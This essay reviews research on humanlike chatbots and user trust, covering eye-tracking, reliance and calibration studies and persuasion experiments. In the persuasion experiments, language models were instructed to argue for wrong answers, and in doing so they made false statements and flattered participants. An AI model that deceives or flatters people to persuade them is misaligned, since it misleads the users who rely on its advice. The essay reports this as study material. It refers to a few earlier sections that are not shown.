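A face on the screen can compete for attention with the advice beside it. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 80 students in Shenzhen as they viewed 18 static mock-ups of a medical chatbot. Each showed a photograph of a woman, a cartoon face or an abstract icon. The chatbot's replies either expressed sympathy and reassurance or gave the same medical information neutrally.

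Students looked at the photograph about three times as long as at the icon. With the photograph, they spent about 7% longer looking at the whole screen but about 13% less time on the text of the conversation. Even so, their trust ratings were highest for the photograph. They looked at the text about a third longer when the replies were sympathetic rather than neutral, but the sympathetic replies also had more sentences.

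The researchers did not vary the accuracy of the medical information, so the students had nothing to check, and spending less time reading may not have harmed them. Each student also rated all 18 screens, which made it easy to guess what the researchers had varied and may have exaggerated the effect on trust.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Average gaze time on the text differed by 15 units between the icon and the cartoon, with a spread of about 16 units among the 80 students. A difference that large would be highly significant no matter how strongly each student's scores with the two images correlated, yet Ouyang and colleagues report it as non-significant. A face plausibly draws people's eyes away from the text, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

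Laboratory studies give mixed results on how strongly faces attract attention. Henschel, Bargel and Cross, in *Faces do not attract more attention than non-social distractors*, adapted the Stroop task, in which people try to ignore distracting information, and found that faces drew no more attention than non-social distractors. Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler, in *Humans Can’t Resist Robot Eyes*, compared an arrow, abstract robot eyes and photographed human eyes as signals of where to look, and concluded that people follow robot eyes by reflex. Both results could be right, because eyes may direct people's gaze even if faces don't stand out from other distractions.

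A robot's eyes help people only if they direct attention to something relevant. Skantze et al. (2013) found that a robot's supportive gaze improved people's performance on a map-drawing task and reduced their mental effort. Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) studied an industrial robot with a decorative face, whose eyes did not correspond to its movements, and found that the face distracted people from the task. People also judged the robot to be less reliable when it had the face. The researchers varied the face itself, so this is fairly direct evidence that it caused the distraction. But where people look is only an indirect measure of whether they miss errors.

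Ratings and behaviour diverged again in a virtual-reality experiment by Matias, Menezes and Sousa. People rated work robots with eyes as slightly more trustworthy than those without, but the researchers took pupil size and task times as signs that people were less comfortable working with the robots that had eyes. Pupil size also changes with mental effort, so the eyes may have been distracting rather than unpleasant, but they do not seem to have made the work easier.

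### Scrutiny of a humanlike chatbot

People can pay close attention to a chatbot without questioning its advice. In *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, Zhang and Abdullah (2026) ran three online experiments with 832 people in China. In one experiment, 234 people received a health-product recommendation from a chatbot with either an abstract icon and formal language, or a realistic photograph, a personal name and a warm manner.

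The more humanlike people found the chatbot, the more they said they relied on it, with a correlation of 0.39. How humanlike they found it hardly correlated with their calibration (0.06). Its correlation with how carefully they said they analysed the chatbot's recommendation was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

Calibration here means the accuracy of people's confidence in their own knowledge. Participants answered eight factual questions about the recommendations and stated how sure they were of each answer, from 50% to 100%. The researchers calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A person could score well by knowing which product facts they remembered and still accept a bad recommendation.

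The contrast between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. With 234 people, the correlation with calibration could be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.19, which leaves room for a small benefit. Reliance was a questionnaire rating rather than a record of what people chose, and both correlations use people's impressions of the chatbot rather than the randomly assigned designs. The calibration scores are also reported inconsistently. Their spread is 0.052 in the description of the measure but 0.26 in the table of results. The researchers reversed the scale for the table, but that cannot change the spread.

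Another of their experiments better supports the engagement argument. A financial chatbot advised 286 people on an investment, and for half of them it made three slips. It repeated a question, gave a reply that did not fit the conversation, and recommended something that partly contradicted the person's stated attitude to risk. With the most humanlike chatbot, people who saw the slips rated how carefully they had analysed the advice at 5.12 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.87 for those who did not. The difference was smaller with the less humanlike versions.

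The researchers randomly assigned both the design and the slips, so this result supports a causal claim. People seem to expect more of a humanlike chatbot and to look harder when it disappoints them. But they rated their own carefulness, and a repeated question is easier to notice than a wrong registration deadline in fluent prose. When nothing looks wrong, a humanlike cue may even reduce checking, which could be why the students in the diabetes experiment decided faster with the doctor's photograph.

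Zhang and Abdullah also conclude that moderate humanlikeness leads to the best decisions. In their third experiment, 312 people chose a smartphone, and they report that these choices were closest to those of experts at a perceived humanlikeness of 4.31 out of 7. But the peak calculated from the published coefficients is about 3.4, and the curve again relies on people's impressions. The curve is therefore too weak a basis for recommending any particular degree of humanlikeness.

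### Four experiments with a persuasive adviser

Jones and colleagues tested the later steps of the argument in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions, usually in a typed conversation of up to five minutes, and could change their answers.

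On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on that last question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
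| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, differed only in feedback. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation relied more on a model that had been right. Students who received no feedback switched answers about nine times in ten, regardless of whether the model had been right.

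The last question in these experiments was one on which the student had been least confident, at a little over 20% on average. Students had little reason to defend their answers to it. Because nearly all of them switched, a good record could hardly have made a difference. The researchers also ran the two experiments at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The third experiment removed both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it.

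With feedback, the model persuaded 67% of students after a perfect record and 21% after four wrong answers. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the ten-point difference in favour of the worse model could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that a good record could still have added about ten points without feedback, but nothing close to the 46 points it added with feedback.

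### What people did with feedback

In the third experiment, feedback lowered acceptance of the unhelpful model's advice by 27 percentage points and raised acceptance of the helpful model's advice by 29. Jones and colleagues conclude overall that reliance starts high and then falls. This fits the first two experiments well, but reliance there had little room to rise. Confirmation that the model had been right made a large difference when students had to give up an answer they were sure of.

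This extra reliance on the helpful model harmed the students, because its last answer was wrong. Two thirds of those who had received feedback confirming its perfect record gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Their decision was not unreasonable, since the model had been right four times out of four, while about 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Feedback made the students much more sensitive to the adviser's reliability but did not teach them to recognise an error by an adviser that was usually right.

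Even repeated failures did not always stop people from following a model. In the first experiment, students who had seen the model get all four answers wrong rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still switched to its answer on the last question. They may have switched partly because they were unsure of their own answers, since someone guessing between two options has little to lose by switching. But if a model has been wrong every time, that is a good reason to choose the option it didn't give.

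Participants also had trouble working out why the model was wrong. They rated accidental error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to argue for wrong answers. People who notice that an aid is unreliable may therefore still misjudge what it will do next, since an aid instructed to mislead them may be less dependable on other topics than one that errs by accident.

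### Conversations and bare hints

The third experiment also tested whether people need a conversation to learn how reliable an adviser is. Half the students saw only a hint that named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason. Across all conditions, conversations persuaded 42% of students on the last question, while hints persuaded 17%.

With feedback, a good record raised acceptance of hints from 6% to 25%, a gain of 19 points. The gain in conversations was 46 points, but how the two compare depends on the scale, as it did with d-prime. Jones and colleagues chose in advance to compare odds, and on that scale the gains did not differ significantly. On a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, the gain was larger in conversations (37 points against 18), but the difference only just reached significance.

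The lack of an interaction between format and record is weak evidence that format makes no difference to how people respond to an adviser's record. In the units of the main analysis, a good record had an effect of 2.5 in conversation. The estimated difference in this effect between the formats was about 0.5, with a margin of error of about 1.6, so conversation might make people considerably more sensitive to an adviser's record, or slightly less so.

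The simplest explanation of the main result is that people treat the adviser's answer as a cue and learn from feedback how reliable it is. They can do this even when the adviser gives only a single line of text. Conversation makes any given answer more persuasive, whether or not it also helps people learn whom to believe.

### How a conversation exposes a weak argument

The early questions of the third experiment best support the engagement argument. Among students who got no feedback and whose first answer differed from the model's, 81% of those in conversation accepted the model's answer when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Among those given hints, 25% accepted it when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Students in conversation distinguished right from wrong advice with a d-prime of about 0.9, while students given hints did slightly worse than chance.

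Compared with a hint, conversation raised acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and of right advice by 56. Whether it leaves people with more right answers depends on how often the adviser is right when it disagrees with them. If the adviser is right in half of these disagreements, people who respond as these students did will end up with the right answer about two thirds of the time after a conversation and just under half the time after a hint. If it is always wrong, they will keep the right answer 52% of the time after a conversation and 68% after a hint. Conversation leads to more right answers as long as the adviser is right in more than about 22% of disagreements.

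This calculation is only an illustration, because the 81% and the 48% came from different students, one group hearing only right answers from the model and the other only wrong ones. The gap was also small on the first question (65% against 59%) and grew afterwards, which could mean students were gradually forming an opinion of the model. But the model's record had no detectable effect on the last question, and in the second experiment the students without feedback showed a large gap on their first question (88% against 54%).

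The first and last questions across the experiments, excluding the last question of the third experiment, allow a cleaner comparison because whether the model argued for the truth did not depend on its record. In these 677 conversations, it persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a d-prime of only about 0.3.

The difference also depended strongly on how sure people had been. At 50% confidence, they were practically as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. People therefore seem to need some knowledge to spot a bad argument, and they often consult a chatbot because they lack it. A voter who has no idea when registration closes is closer to 50% confidence than to 90%.

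The transcripts suggest how people who were confident caught some of the errors. When models argued for wrong answers, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, which a knowledgeable person could challenge. They used more mathematics and general principles when they argued for right answers. About half of all participants asked probing questions, and 31% openly disagreed.

Across all the questions, models that argued for a wrong answer abandoned it in 11% of conversations in which the participant initially disagreed, and in fewer than 3% of those in which the participant initially agreed. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its ten-day size. The answer is day nine, and when the model had to argue for day five, it abandoned that answer in 54% of conversations.

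A model that backed down was almost certainly wrong. In 1,467 conversations in which models argued for a right answer, only one conceded. This made concession a highly valid cue, like the informative inflection in the ship classifier's voice, but a rare one. It may also depend on the model. GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, conceded some of its arguments, but GPT-5, used in the fourth, conceded none in 702 conversations. (The researchers had also removed the two questions that produced the most concessions, which explains part of the change.)

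More engagement did not reliably protect people from being persuaded. In the second experiment, participants who exchanged more messages were slightly harder to persuade, but there was no such relationship in the third or fourth. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. These are correlations, but they suggest that resistance to persuasion depends more on how people think during a conversation than on how long they talk.

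A friendly manner may even make weak arguments harder to resist. Jones and colleagues found that when a model flattered a participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. But they did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. GPT-5 flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive, so flattery may help a model persuade people but isn't necessary.

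### Doubts about an answer and doubts about the adviser

The engagement argument failed most clearly at its last step. Students who received no feedback rejected many of the unhelpful model's early claims, but on the final question they followed it as readily as other students followed the helpful model. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

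Some students noticed that something was wrong. In the second experiment, they estimated that the helpful model had made fewer errors than the unhelpful one (average ratings of 3.0 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but their reliance did not follow these estimates. A designer who asked users whether they had noticed errors could therefore get an encouraging answer even if no one had changed their behaviour.

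The experiments may understate how well people usually learn without feedback. A user who knows something about a subject can normally judge an adviser by how often they agree. If the user is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of questions, and one who is right half the time will agree on 50%. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. On the first four questions, every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and the participant was wrong on two of the four.

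Earlier experiments with human advisers included such clues, and people learned from them. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, so they could notice when an adviser was centuries off. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisers who agreed with them confidently. A machine doesn't have to be humanlike to provide either kind of clue, but the user has to know roughly what a good answer looks like.

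### A good record and a human adviser

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers analysed the final answers of 263 US adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. When the adviser was GPT-5, acceptance of the final answer rose from 55% if the adviser had been right half the time to 90% if it had always been right. With human advisers, acceptance rose only from 45% to 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This contrast between GPT-5 and human advisers was statistically significant.

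Participants gave human advisers almost no credit for a good record, which looks like the blunted response to reliability that some researchers fear from humanlike machines. But the human advisers also explained their answers much less well than the model did. Their messages were about a quarter as long, and when they had to argue for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One person arguing for a true claim wrote that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Participants could reasonably doubt such an adviser even after learning that the answer had been right.

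There is no sign that seeming human made an adviser more persuasive. The researchers called every adviser simply "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the model recognised it as an AI system, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. Human advisers persuaded about half of their participants, whether those participants thought they were talking to a person (51%) or an AI (47%). However, the groups were small, and the researchers did not assign these beliefs.

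People may have been better at telling right from wrong advice when it came from a person. Human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one, while the model persuaded 78% and 63%. The gap between right and wrong answers was larger for human advisers, but not by a statistically significant amount. If the difference is real, one likely reason is that people struggle to defend a claim they believe is false. Human advisers were least persuasive when they argued for a wrong answer against their own correct one.

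None of the four experiments isolates the effect of humanlike cues. A conversation seems more human than a hint, but it also differs in its length, its arguments and the chance to ask questions. A person and a language model also differ in knowledge and fluency.

The models were also told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed to give false information, which made their advice unlike most chatbot advice. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake might correct itself when a user asks a good question, or might defend the mistake less skilfully. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to deliberate persuasion than of how often they would notice an accidental error.

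### Learning from visible errors

People also adjust their reliance on a plain tool when they can see its errors, though not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could compare each result with the intended diagram and afterwards saw a summary of the tool's record.

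They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people who care only about their average winnings do best to bid what they expect to win. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

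If the tool had kept the same success rates, the expected winnings would have been $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing so may explain some of their caution. But to shrink the 20-cent gap to 6 cents, those doubts alone would have to cut the chance of success participants expected by about 70%, and bids would then have been much lower than they were. People evidently responded too weakly to the errors, even with clear feedback and money at stake.

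Anthis and colleagues also tested a version of the easy-error hypothesis. Bids averaged $0.23 when the tool had failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 when it had failed on complex ones, not a significant difference. Perhaps people care less about which errors a tool makes when they can see and count them all.

Nothing in this experiment was designed to seem human, so people can respond weakly to reliability even when an aid isn't humanlike. A friendly manner could weaken that response further, or strengthen it by holding people's attention, but no experiment here varied both friendliness and feedback.

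Outside the laboratory, feedback is seldom so complete. Jones and colleagues point out that it may arrive late, as with financial or career advice, or depend on many things besides the advice. On some political and personal matters it never arrives. A voter who copies a wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may not discover the mistake until it is too late to register. One who copies the right deadline, or never uses the chatbot's answer, may get no feedback. Checking a few of the chatbot's answers against an official page would give these voters feedback sooner, whether the chatbot is friendly or curt.
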